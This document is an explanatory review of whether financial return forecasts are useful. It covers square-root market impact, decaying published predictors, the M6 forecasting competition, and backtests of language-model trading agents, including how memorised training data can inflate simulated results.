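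### Large orders move the price

An investor who buys a lot of shares pushes the price up before the order is complete. Researchers call this market impact, and it typically follows a square-root law:

impact ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024) supports this relationship with a complete survey of the Tokyo stock exchange. For Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) estimates Y at about 0.7, or 0.34 after correcting for how it reconstructed large orders from anonymous data. At 2% daily volatility, an order for 1% of a day's volume therefore moves the price by 0.07–0.14%, and an order ten times larger moves it about three times as much.

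Price impact limits how much money a signal can make. If the expected gain is e per dollar before impact, and impact costs k√Q per dollar on an order of Q dollars, the expected profit is Q(e − k√Q). This is highest when the impact cost per dollar equals two thirds of e. The best order size is then proportional to e² and the maximum profit to e³, so halving the edge cuts the maximum profit to an eighth. A signal can therefore be useful to someone investing $100,000 but negligible for a fund with $10 billion.

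### Winning often and losing money

The break-even formula assumes that gains and losses are equally large. A trader who gains 0.5% on 60% of trades and loses 1% on the other 40% loses an average of 0.1% per trade. With an average gain of G and an average loss of L, the break-even accuracy is L/(G + L), which is 67% here. Dorfman and McIntosh point out that, because volatility changes, the timing of correct forecasts can matter more than their frequency.

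A strategy can also make money while losing most of its trades. Trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, typically close losing trades quickly and keep winning ones for longer. *Trend followers lose more often than they gain* shows that on a pure random walk, where their average profit is zero, they can win anywhere from almost none to half of their trades. The share of winning trades mostly reflects the style of trading. Someone who wins only 40% of trades can still make money if the average gain is more than one and a half times the average loss.

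### Beating the price

A bettor also needs a higher chance of winning than the price implies. Standard odds at American bookmakers require a stake of $110 to win $100, so the bettor has to win 52.4% of the time to break even. The gambler with a 52% chance of winning, who should stake 4% of wealth at even money, would lose an average of 80 cents on each $110 bet at these odds.

If a contract costs q and pays $1 when an event with true probability p happens, Kelly's stake is (p − q)/(1 − q) of wealth. The stake is zero when p equals q, however predictable the event, as with the biased coin earlier.

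An analyst may correctly predict that a company's profits will grow by 20%, but if other investors expected 25%, the share price will probably fall when the company announces its results. To make money, the analyst has to predict how the news will differ from what the price already reflects.

### Profits and forecast errors

Companies pay for professional forecasts even though simple models often have equally small errors. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that companies care about profits, which the usual error statistics measure poorly. They found only a very weak relationship between the size of a forecaster's errors and the profits from trading on the forecasts. According to Dorfman and McIntosh, the forecasts were of interest rates on US Treasury bills, and larger errors often went with higher profits. Directional accuracy, by contrast, was significantly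 correlated with profits.

The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme example of a less accurate forecast being more profitable. A series rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5, and another always predicts a rise of 100.5. The first has an error of 1 and the second an error of 100, but only the second's forecasts would make money for someone betting on the direction.

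This is consistent with Zhang's formula, in which R² rises with directional accuracy, because the formula applies only to forecasts of the right size. A forecast that is much too large doesn't affect a trader who bets a fixed amount on the direction.

Leitch and Tanner later made a similar argument about forecasts of national output. In *Professional economic forecasts*, they found that professionals predicted direction better than cheap alternatives did, but were not better by the usual error measures. But they chose directional accuracy because it had tracked profits from trading on interest rate forecasts, and few users of output forecasts trade on them in the same way.

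Dorfman and McIntosh compared ways of choosing among three forecasters of hog prices each quarter from 1977 to 1992. Following the forecaster with the smallest recent squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, while following the one with the highest recent profit earned $669. The quarterly results had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, so each average has a standard error of about $250 or more, and the difference could easily be luck.

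The evidence shows that small forecast errors don't guarantee profits, but not that direction is always the best measure, since a trader can be right about the market's direction most of the time and still lose money.

### Decisions outside markets

Outside markets, a forecast is valuable only if it changes what somebody does. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, Clive Granger and Hashem Pesaran recommend judging forecasts by the decisions people make with them, as meteorologists have long done. They illustrate this with a choice between two actions when there are two possible outcomes.

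Suppose a company can pay a yearly fee for a credit line that would save it $10 million in a recession. The fee is worth paying if the chance of a recession that year is greater than the fee divided by $10 million. If recessions happen in 11% of years, and an indicator puts the chance at 16% in half of all years and 6% in the rest, the indicator explains less than 3% of the variance in whether a recession happens.

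| Annual fee | Decision without the indicator | Decision with the indicator | Average saving from the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Always pay | Always pay | Nothing |
| $1.2 million | Never pay | Pay when the chance is 16% | $0.2 million a year |
| $2 million | Never pay | Never pay | Nothing |

The indicator is equally accurate in all three cases, but it is useful only when the fee lies between $0.6 million and $1.6 million. If the bank watches the same indicator and raises its fee whenever a recession looks likely, the company, like the bettor, has to know something the price doesn't reflect.

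A small R² is usually worth little when the decision is about quantity. A bakery loses money on unsold bread if it bakes too much and on missed sales if it bakes too little. If demand follows a bell curve and the bakery chooses the best quantity, its expected loss is proportional to the standard deviation of its forecast error. A forecast with an R² of 1% reduces that standard deviation by only 0.5%. If the bakery would otherwise lose $100,000 a year to these errors, the forecast saves it about $500. A forecast with an R² of 50% would save it about $29,000.

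## Whether a signal lasts

A signal estimated from past data helps a forecaster only if the relationship behind it continues to hold. Sceptics doubt that economic relationships are stable enough for that.

### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A roulette player faces risk, while a company launching a new kind of product faces uncertainty because it has no long record of similar launches from which to calculate the odds.

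Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, argue in effect that nearly all economic forecasting involves uncertainty in Knight's sense. For ten coin tosses, the best forecast is five heads, and the chance of exactly five is 24.6%. Anyone can work this out because the tosses are independent and the coin never changes. In economic series, observations depend on one another, the process that generates them changes, and nobody can observe the true probabilities. So forecasters make large errors and can't reliably say how large they will be.

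Their main evidence is the daily change in the Dow Jones since 1900. Its average ranged from 0.001% in the 1930s to 0.059% in the 1990s. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to $10,334 over the 1930s and $44,307 over the 1990s. The standard deviation of the daily change ranged from 0.65% in the 1960s to 1.85% in the 1930s.

The changing averages are weaker evidence than they look. With a daily standard deviation of 1.85%, the average over a decade of trading days has a standard error of more than 0.03%, so the highest and lowest averages are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. Luck could easily produce a gap of that size. The changes in volatility are far too large for luck to explain.

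### When a few days dominate

Price changes also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve implies. Among 29,339 daily changes in the Dow, Makridakis and Taleb count 184 that were more than four standard deviations from the average, where a bell curve would produce about two. The largest change was 21 standard deviations from the average.

Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of heavy tails, is zero for a bell curve. For the Dow it was 1.89 in the 1970s and 68.84 in the 1980s, which included the 1987 crash. A forecaster could not have predicted from the 1970s data how extreme the worst day of the 1980s would be.

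Heavy tails make R² unstable. Suppose an index has a daily standard deviation of 1%, the benchmark forecast is zero, and a forecaster's signal has a population R² of 0.5%. A typical forecast is then 0.07% above or below zero. The table compares a year of 250 ordinary days with the same year plus one day on which the index falls by 20%.

| Year | Benchmark's squared errors | Model's squared errors | R² |
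|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 250 | 248.75 | 0.50% |
| Crash, after a forecast of +0.07% | 650 | 651.55 | −0.24% |
| Crash, after a forecast of −0.07% | 650 | 645.95 | 0.62% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in all three cases. But the crash accounts for 62% of the benchmark's squared errors, so the score depends mostly on whether one tiny forecast happened to have the right sign.

Using absolute errors largely solves this problem, because the wrong forecast before the crash then counts for 0.07, the same as on any other day. But it doesn't protect an investor from a 20% loss. Makridakis and Taleb therefore recommend basing decisions on how large forecast errors could be and what they would cost, and preparing to survive them.

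### Luck, traders or a changed economy

A pattern can fade because it was never real, because traders removed it or because the economy changed. The best-known attempt to separate the first two causes is a 2016 article by McLean and Pontiff, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They took 97 variables that academic studies had used to predict which shares would do better than others. For each variable, they calculated the return from buying the 20% of shares it ranked highest and selling short the 20% it ranked lowest. They then compared these returns across three periods.

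| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Fall from the original return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The percentages come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the averages.

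If the original results had been pure luck, the returns should have dropped to about zero once the sample ended, but they fell by only 26%. McLean and Pontiff treat that 26% as the most that luck and data snooping could explain, since some traders probably read the research and traded on it before publication. Returns fell by a further 32 percentage points after publication, when many more traders could know about the pattern.

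Other evidence suggests that returns fell because traders acted on the published research. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares involved, and short sellers bet more heavily against the ones that the predictor ranked lowest. Returns fell less where trading was expensive or risky. The effect of publication remained after McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general downward trend in returns.

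The timing of the decline in returns supports the view that luck was a minor cause. According to *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022), returns were about 25% lower three years after the original sample ended, 40% lower after five years and 50% lower after ten. The effect of luck should disappear within months, so it can't explain a decline that continues for a decade.

It is less clear that publication caused the rest of the decline. Without using economic theory, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for those that had predicted returns with a t-statistic above 2. After the original sample periods, the returns from these ratios were 51% of their earlier level, compared with 53% for published predictors. Most of the ratios had never appeared in a journal, so publication can't have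 directly caused their decline. Traders may still have removed some of these patterns, because many of the best ratios measured the same things as published predictors, such as investment and share issuance.

The same study tracked how the types of ratio that worked best in 1963–1980 performed in later years. On average, their returns didn't fall between 1981 and 2004, but since then they have been only 40% as large as in the original period. When many patterns weaken at the same time, it suggests that the market itself has changed, for example through cheaper trading and faster computers. These changes also helped traders exploit patterns, so the second and third causes are hard to separate.

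Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann sorted the published predictors by the explanation their discoverers gave, and those attributed to risk did no better afterwards than the ratios from the blind search. A reward for bearing risk should last, because investors have no reason to trade on it until it disappears, so either the explanations were wrong or the rewards for risk changed.

### What remained after 2005

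*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) updated the evidence with about 200 published predictors. The table gives the median monthly return, before trading costs, from buying the favoured shares and selling the others short.

| | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Excluding the smallest companies | 0.26% | 0.07% |

They also estimated how much of the difference between good and bad predictors was luck. If every predictor were worthless, the t-statistics would still vary by chance, with a variance of 1. For larger companies after 2005, the variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it (1 − 1/1.09) reflects real differences. Multiplying the best predictor's return by that share reduces it from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

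This calculation doesn't rule out a small return common to most predictors, and two thirds of them still made money before costs. But even low trading costs would use up a return of 0.07% a month. Chen and Welch conclude that the patterns were real and that traders have largely removed them in the shares that big investors can buy. They leave open whether machine-learning models that combine many predictors can do better, but cite estimates that combinations earned only 0–0.2% a month after costs in the later period.

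Falling returns alone don't prove that too many traders were following the same strategy, because changes in risk, costs or the shares included can produce the same decline (*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, 2025). *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compared the past returns advertised for new investment strategies with their returns in the year after launch. Returns fell most for strategies launched after an unusually good period for their type, while the number of competing launches had no clear direct effect. This fits the simpler explanation that providers launch strategies after a lucky run.

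### Predictability that comes and goes

Timmermann (2008) suggests in *Elusive Return Predictability* that forecasting methods have a life cycle. A new method works while few people know about it, its record attracts money, and the resulting trades move prices until the method stops working. He calls this "creative self-destruction". On this view, most methods should have poor records over several decades, even if some worked well for a few years.

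He tested this on monthly US share returns from 1970 to 2005, using nine models that ranged from a plain historical average to neural networks. When the models were fitted to all past data, none of the other eight beat the historical average on the market index weighted by company size. The simple average of all nine forecasts beat it, with an out-of-sample R² of about 0.9%. A model based on economic statistics worked in 1974–76, after the first oil shock, and again in 1983–87, but rarely at other times.

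Timmermann then tried to exploit such periods. His rule used the average forecast only when both it and at least one model had recently done well. Otherwise, the rule used the historical average. It beat the historical average in 14 of 20 versions, with an R² between −0.3% and 0.9% across all 20. The best version did no better than using the average forecast all the time, although the test periods differed slightly.

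In *Pockets of Predictability*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) made a stronger claim about daily US returns. They reported short periods of significant predictability separated by long periods with none, and suggested that these "pockets" arise because investors update their beliefs too slowly. Their method has three steps:

1. Each day, regress market returns on a predictor, such as the Treasury bill rate, using about two and a half years of past data and giving recent days more weight.
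2. Record how much smaller the regression's squared error was than that of the historical average.
3. Fit a trend line to these gains over about a year. If the line predicts a gain today, the market is in a pocket.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in *Pockets of Predictability: A Replication*, found that the code for the third step also used data from after the forecast date. They concluded that most of the findings no longer held without this later data.

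In *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) admitted the error and revised the method. They shrank the forecasts towards zero, replaced the trend line with a weighted average and ignored pockets shorter than 21 trading days. Pockets then covered 27–32% of the sample. With the dividend-price ratio as the predictor, the R² for daily returns was 0.10% inside pockets and slightly below zero outside. Trading on single predictors earned 2.7–5.5% a year more than market exposure explained.

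In *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Cakici and colleagues identified nine choices in the revised method and tested all 19,440 combinations of reasonable alternatives. Most combinations were not significantly more accurate than the historical average. One strategy's extra return fell from 4.51% a year to 1.65% when they restored the trend line, and to 1.05% when they shrank forecasts towards the historical average instead of zero. After 1990, most versions earned almost nothing extra.

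The 19,440 versions overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The two large drops are more damaging, because Farmer and his coauthors had used both alternatives in earlier work and had described the trend line as unimportant. Messore's (2025) master's thesis, *Daily Returns Predictability*, extended the data to 2024 and found that shrinking the forecasts recovers part of what is lost when the leak is removed. Predictability may well vary over time, but there is only weak evidence that anyone can identify the predictable periods as they happen.

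### How much history to use

A forecaster who suspects that a relationship is changing can drop old data. This leaves fewer observations, so noise has more influence on the estimate. Suppose the link between a predictor and returns drifts at random, and let q be the variance of its monthly change. If the predictor has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecaster uses the last T months, the expected estimation error is roughly

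Var(ε)/T + qT/3

The first term is the effect of noise, which shrinks as T grows. The second is the effect of outdated data, which grows with T. The total is smallest when

T = √(3 × Var(ε)/q)

The table applies this to the index from the earlier examples, with a current population R² of 1%. In the drifting case, the link typically changes over 20 years by as much as its current size.

| Training window | Expected out-of-sample R², stable link | Expected out-of-sample R², drifting link |
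|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −0.67% | −0.75% |
| 10 years | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| 20 years | 0.58% | 0.25% |
| 40 years | 0.79% | 0.13% |
| 80 years | 0.90% | −0.44% |

The best window for the drifting link is about 22 years, and even then the forecaster captures only a quarter of the signal. If the link drifted twice as fast, the best window would be 11 years and the expected R² would be about −0.5%, so a forecaster using this method would do better to ignore the signal, even though it would exist at every date.

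Old data can be useful even after a sudden change. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how strong the link is between a predictor and the outcome, and the link then weakens by a quarter. If the forecaster keeps using the old value, the R² is about 0.5%, compared with a best possible 0.56%. A forecaster who started again with only new data would need more than 130 years of it to be as accurate.

Timmermann's results agree with this. He repeated his tests using only the last ten years of data instead of all the data since 1959. Across eleven forecasting methods and three series of share returns, the forecasts based on the shorter window were less accurate in all 33 comparisons.

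Coqueret and Laguerre show that, for a regression with fewer predictors than observations, a change in the link between predictors and outcome adds the squared difference between the old and new coefficients to the forecast error, so large changes add much more error than small ones. More data from the old period cannot reduce this part of the error. One compromise is to keep the old data but give them less weight, though the forecaster still has to decide how quickly the weights should fall.

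### Replies to the sceptics

Forecasters can average several models' forecasts without knowing which model is right. Averaging cancels some of the errors, and a change in the economy is unlikely to damage every model equally. For the same index, suppose nine models each forecast the signal plus an error with a variance of 0.2, which is more than the signal's variance of 0.16. Each model alone has an expected R² of −0.25%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the nine count as only 1.8 independent forecasts, but their average still has an R² of about 0.3%. Timmermann found the same pattern.

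Many economic series also have features that change slowly. Makridakis and Taleb's own figures illustrate this for 4,004 series from two forecasting competitions, most of them economic, financial or business data. A forecast of no change had an average error of 17.9%. Adjusting for the season cut this to 16.0%, averaging recent values cut it to 15.0%, and adding a trend that gradually levels off cut it to 13.6%. A more sophisticated method did slightly worse, at 14.2%. Using simple, lasting patterns reduced the error by about a quarter, though few of these series were prices that traders could profit from predicting.

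Forecasters may still be able to estimate uncertainty when volatility changes. As evidence that errors are not independent, Makridakis and Taleb note that the Dow moved by more than three standard deviations on more than half of the trading days between 15 September and 1 December 2008. But GARCH models rely on this dependence, and after the first large fall they would have forecast more large moves.

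Averaging forecasts cannot help when every model fails at once. None of Timmermann's methods predicted returns during the long rise in share prices in the late 1990s. The versions of his rule that evaluated models on their performance over the previous ten years, and required an R² of at least 2%, used the historical average as the forecast in every month after 1993.

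## Live tests of human and AI forecasters

Most of the evidence so far comes from backtests, in which a researcher applies a method to past data. Hindsight can affect the results through the choice of predictors, a mistake in the code or, for an AI model, its training data. A live test removes this problem because forecasters submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### The M6 competition

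Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, describe a live contest that ran from March 2022 to early 2023, with $300,000 in prizes. It covered 50 large US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that people can buy and sell like shares. In each of 12 four-week rounds, teams submitted two things:

- **Forecasts.** For each asset, a team gave the probability that its return would fall in the bottom fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on up to the top.
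- **A portfolio.** A team could buy assets or sell them short, in any mixture.

The organizers scored forecasts with the ranked probability score. For each asset, let F be the total probability that a team gave to the lowest j fifths, and let Q be 1 if the asset finished in one of them and 0 if it didn't. Then

score = average of (Q − F)² over j = 1 to 5

Lower forecast scores were better, and missing by one quintile added less to the score than missing by four. The benchmark forecast gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each quintile, which always scores 0.16 on average. The portfolio score was the total return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns, and the benchmark portfolio held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

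| Result over the whole contest | Teams out of 163 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the forecasting benchmark | 38 | 23.3% |
| Beat the investment benchmark | 47 | 28.8% |
| Beat both | 11 | 6.7% |

If the two skills were unrelated, 23.3% × 28.8% = 6.7% of teams should have beaten both benchmarks, and 6.7% did. Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

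Some teams didn't try very hard. Twenty-five copied the forecasting benchmark, and 39 made one submission at the start and never updated it. The teams that did try were often overconfident. Even among the 38 that beat the benchmark, events they thought very likely happened less often than they had predicted. Averaging all the teams' forecasts gave a better score than the benchmark, because the average was less extreme.

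### Good forecasts that couldn't pick winners

The best team scored 0.1565, about 2% better than the forecasting benchmark. Three teams beat that benchmark in all 12 rounds. A team with an even chance in each round would do that once in 4,096 contests, so this looks like real skill. No team beat the investment benchmark in every round.

The forecasting skill was probably in predicting volatility. Volatile assets tend to finish near the top or the bottom, and calm ones in the middle. Suppose half the assets are calm and half are volatile, with these probabilities:

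| | Bottom fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Top fifth | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm assets | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.127 |
| Volatile assets | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 0.183 |

A forecaster who knows which assets are volatile but not which will rise would average 0.155, better than the winning score.

*Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2024) describes a contest entry that used this approach. Vilar combined each asset's own history with the past results of shares and ETFs as groups, and finished eighth in forecasting with a score of 0.1573. He says that such forecasts are largely useless for investing because they raise the chances of a very good and a very bad return about equally. This explains why skill in forecasting was unrelated to skill in investing.

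Peter Cotton, a quantitative investor, took his volatility estimates from the options market, where prices rise when traders expect large moves. He told Lokad, a supply-chain software company, that he did this instead of building his own model and that he had no opinion on the direction of any asset. According to his press release, *Worldwide Forecasting Contest Supports Efficient Market Hypothethis* (EINPresswire, 2023), his entry came seventh and beat 96% of participants.

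Cotton concluded that no team had proved it could outperform the options market, and that the efficient-market hypothesis was intact. The result is good evidence that options prices contain volatility forecasts that are hard to improve on. It is much weaker evidence about whether returns are predictable, because a forecaster could nearly win the contest without a view on direction. Another entrant's paper, *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023), likewise reports that the organizers' forecasting benchmark did not follow the market and was easy to beat.

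### Luck and tactics in the investment contest

Investment returns ranged from a 46% loss for the worst team to gains of about 30% for a few teams, while the benchmark gained 0.5%. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether luck alone could explain this spread.

An existing test of equal Sharpe ratios was unreliable with 163 teams and only one year of returns. It found differences in every contest he simulated, even though all the simulated teams were equally good. So he made artificial histories from the real portfolios instead. In each round, he kept or reversed each team's portfolio with equal probability, turning purchases into short sales when he reversed it, so every portfolio had an expected profit of zero. The real results gave a p-value of 0.926, which means that differences as large as those in the contest are common even when nobody has an advantage.

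Staněk also simulated teams that picked assets at random, with 38 purchases, 33 short sales and 29 assets left out. The top 1% of these teams had an annual Sharpe ratio of at least about 1.9, compared with 1.7 in the real contest. He chose the three numbers to match the real teams' results, so the simulation is not fully independent of the contest.

Neither test shows that every team lacked skill. After a year, a team with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is excellent, would on average have a measured ratio only one standard error above zero. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) also found that the contest was too short for most teams to show an advantage over standard indices. Most teams with statistically significant results did worse than the indices.

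Teams also had a reason not to maximize their expected Sharpe ratio. Only the top few won prizes, and a team that holds the same assets as everyone else can't finish far ahead. The published version of Staněk's study, *M6 investment challenge* (2025), reports that teams with a higher proportion of short positions were more than eight times as likely to reach a top rank.

Staněk won the combined prize by placing fourth in forecasting and sixth in investment. In *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (2024), he says his first attempts to turn his forecasts into consistently better portfolios failed.

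### Pretrained time-series models

M6 took place before most of today's time-series foundation models existed. The June 2026 benchmark by Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin tested several of them, including TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-2. Each model received the last 512 daily returns of a share and forecast the next 20 trading days. These models won most of the ten tasks but rarely beat a forecast of zero return by a significant margin.

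The ten tasks cover only five shares, each measured once with percentage returns and once with logarithmic returns. These are almost identical over a day, so the tasks provide less evidence than ten different shares would. The improvements over the zero forecast were around 0.1%.

This was also a backtest. Each forecast used only earlier returns as input, but any pretrained model could still have learned from related prices in the test period.

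Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin also describe a 2025 study by Rahimikia and co-authors, who forecast next-day excess returns on shares around the world. Generic foundation models did worse than standard neural networks and combinations of simpler models. Training the finished foundation models further on new data (fine-tuning) helped only slightly. Training the same kinds of model from scratch on financial data closed most of the gap, and some portfolios based on the forecasts did better than before.

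This makes sense if a generic model mostly learns trends and seasonal cycles, which are strong in electricity demand or retail sales but weak in daily returns. A few hundred returns on one share are too noisy to undo that learning. A model trained from the start on a much larger, worldwide collection of returns learns to treat most of the variation as noise.

### What a language model already knows

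Language models create a more serious problem. They learn from text up to a date known as the training cutoff, and text from 2023 describes what happened to share prices in 2022. A model trained on such text may therefore be using memory instead of forecasting when it trades in a simulation of 2022.

In November 2026, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data (*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, 2026). Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves and got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, not statistically different from zero. By comparison, the best possible forecast of a series with a population R² of 1% has a correlation of only 0.1 with the outcomes.

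Economic forecasts have the same weakness. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) cites a study in which AI models' inflation forecasts became much worse outside the period covered by their training data, as one would expect if memory had helped them within it. For example, the Federal Reserve did not foresee the inflation of 2021, but a model trained on text from 2023 could easily "forecast" it. Good results on past inflation are therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast next year's inflation well.

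Researchers have tried three remedies: hiding the names and dates, testing only on data from after the model's training cutoff, and training models on text that stops at a known date.

### Ten models trading unnamed Chinese shares

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten language models on simulated trading of the shares in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The simulation ran from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The models received only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. Codes replaced company names, and day numbers replaced dates.

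Zhu and colleagues tested this disguise by asking ten models to identify the shares from the same data. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. Five random guesses from 300 companies would succeed less than 2% of the time, so the disguise wasn't perfect. But a model would need to identify both the company and the approximate date to recall what happened next, and no model did so in more than 1.5% of cases.

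Memory affected how the models reasoned. When Step-3.5-Flash could see company names, it bought shares in one company, calling it a "liquor leader", although its data contained nothing about the business. When the names were hidden, it referred only to returns and volatility. However, in the version of the test where models could look up market data, hiding names and dates moved Step-3.5-Flash's median return only from −2.1% to −1.8%.

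Five of the ten models beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus did best with a gain of 85.3%, while GPT-5.5 gained 61.3% and Kimi-K2.6 lost 24.2%. Zhu and colleagues then divided each return into three parts. The market part is what shares in general earned. The style part comes from favouring certain types of share, such as recent winners or volatile ones. The rest is stock selection, the gain or loss from choosing particular companies within those types.

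| Model | Total return | Market part | Style part | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3% | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 23.4% | 38.3% | 23.6% | −38.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7% | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% |

(The table averages several runs of each model, whereas the returns above are medians, so the totals differ.)

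Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection, and its gain was practically zero. The four models that lost most from stock selection also traded the most. All ten gained from their style choices, but they favoured similar types of share in a single period, so these gains may have been luck. A small neural network, an older kind of model, did as well with much less risk. Trained on Chinese prices up to 2022, it made 86.6%, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

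These results come from models available in the spring of 2026 that traded on prices alone. They don't show what a newer model could do, or what the same models could do with news and company accounts.

### A simulated crowd of investors

According to QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026), Steven Edwards had GPT-4o, a much older model, play 100 investors with different philosophies, each of whom chose 50 US shares. He put the 50 most popular choices into a portfolio and measured its returns over 561 trading days from January 2024. The test period began after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

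When he weighted the shares by company size, the portfolio returned 29.5% a year, compared with 15.3% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The portfolio's alpha, the part of its return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles doesn't explain, was about 10% a year, with a t-statistic of 3.27.

This is the strongest positive result among the language-model trading tests, but Edwards does not attribute it to skill. A single neutral request for shares produced a list that overlapped with the crowd's by 92%, so the 100 investors added almost nothing. The list consisted of companies that get a lot of media attention, many of them large technology firms, and the test coincided with a boom in AI shares. The standard adjustment for investment styles has no separate category for such companies. Edwards says only tests in other market conditions can settle whether the result reflects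 skill.

The cutoff also provides less protection than a live test. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so nobody could have used it to choose this portfolio in January. Edwards designed the test after he could see how technology shares had done.

### News by the minute

Wang's main test used both safeguards. Some periods fell after the cutoff, and some runs had names and dates hidden. Six models received price data and recent headlines, and traded the stocks of 56 large US companies once a week in simulations of 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026.

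Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline published at 16:05 counts as known at the 16:00 close. This error accounted for the whole apparent profit of a simple rule Wang tried, which bought after good earnings news and sold short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% with the correct publication times and trading from the next morning.

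The table shows the results for 2026 with names and dates hidden.

| Model or rule | Training cutoff | Return in 2026 | Alpha, annual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | February 2026 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 7.2% | −1.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 6.3% | −1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 2.4% | −3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | −0.6% | −8.7% |
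| Trend-following rule | | 19.0% | |
| S&P 500 fund | | 12.1% | |

None of the 91 runs across the three periods had a statistically significant alpha. A single run could hardly have shown one, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That leaves little room for a useful average edge. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so the ranking in the table means very little.

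Wang then replaced each share that a model bought or sold with a random one from the same industry. The models' trades did about as well as the random ones. He also removed the headlines for two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their returns barely changed. All five models that traded regularly tended to buy the shares with the most positive news, but positive news didn't predict the next week's return.

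Surprisingly, memory didn't produce a significant alpha either. Some runs showed the models real names and dates for 2020 and 2022, which their training data covered. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall the moves of 2022 when Wang asked about them, but apparently made little use of this when choosing trades. A poor backtest result therefore doesn't prove that memory played no part, and a model that searched its memory more deliberately might look highly skilled.

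Wang tested small and mid-size models on some of the most closely watched companies in the world. Larger models or less closely watched shares could give a different result.

### Chasing recent winners

Language models may do badly partly because they copy the human mistake of expecting recent returns to continue. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a language model the past monthly returns of S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. If one share had beaten another by 10 percentage points in the latest month, the model typically forecast that it would beat it by another 3.9 points in the next.

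That is far too much for a series that is nearly all noise. If last month's return did not help predict the next one, forecasts that moved this strongly with it would have an R² of about −16%. The models in the Chinese test also favoured volatile shares that had recently moved a lot, while the older models trained on Chinese prices favoured calmer ones. The study of monthly returns treats this as a bias that further training can reduce.

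### Reading the news before the market opens

Several earlier studies found that language models could predict returns from headlines. Look-ahead bias, in which a model remembers what happened after a headline appeared, could explain such results, but *DatedGPT* (2026) suggests that it isn't the main cause. The study trained a series of small models, each on text that stopped at a fixed year, and used them to label 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral. A label one standard deviation more positive was associated with a 0.283% higher next-day return. The figure was 0.295% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar type. If memory were responsible for most of the effect, the ordinary model should have done much better.

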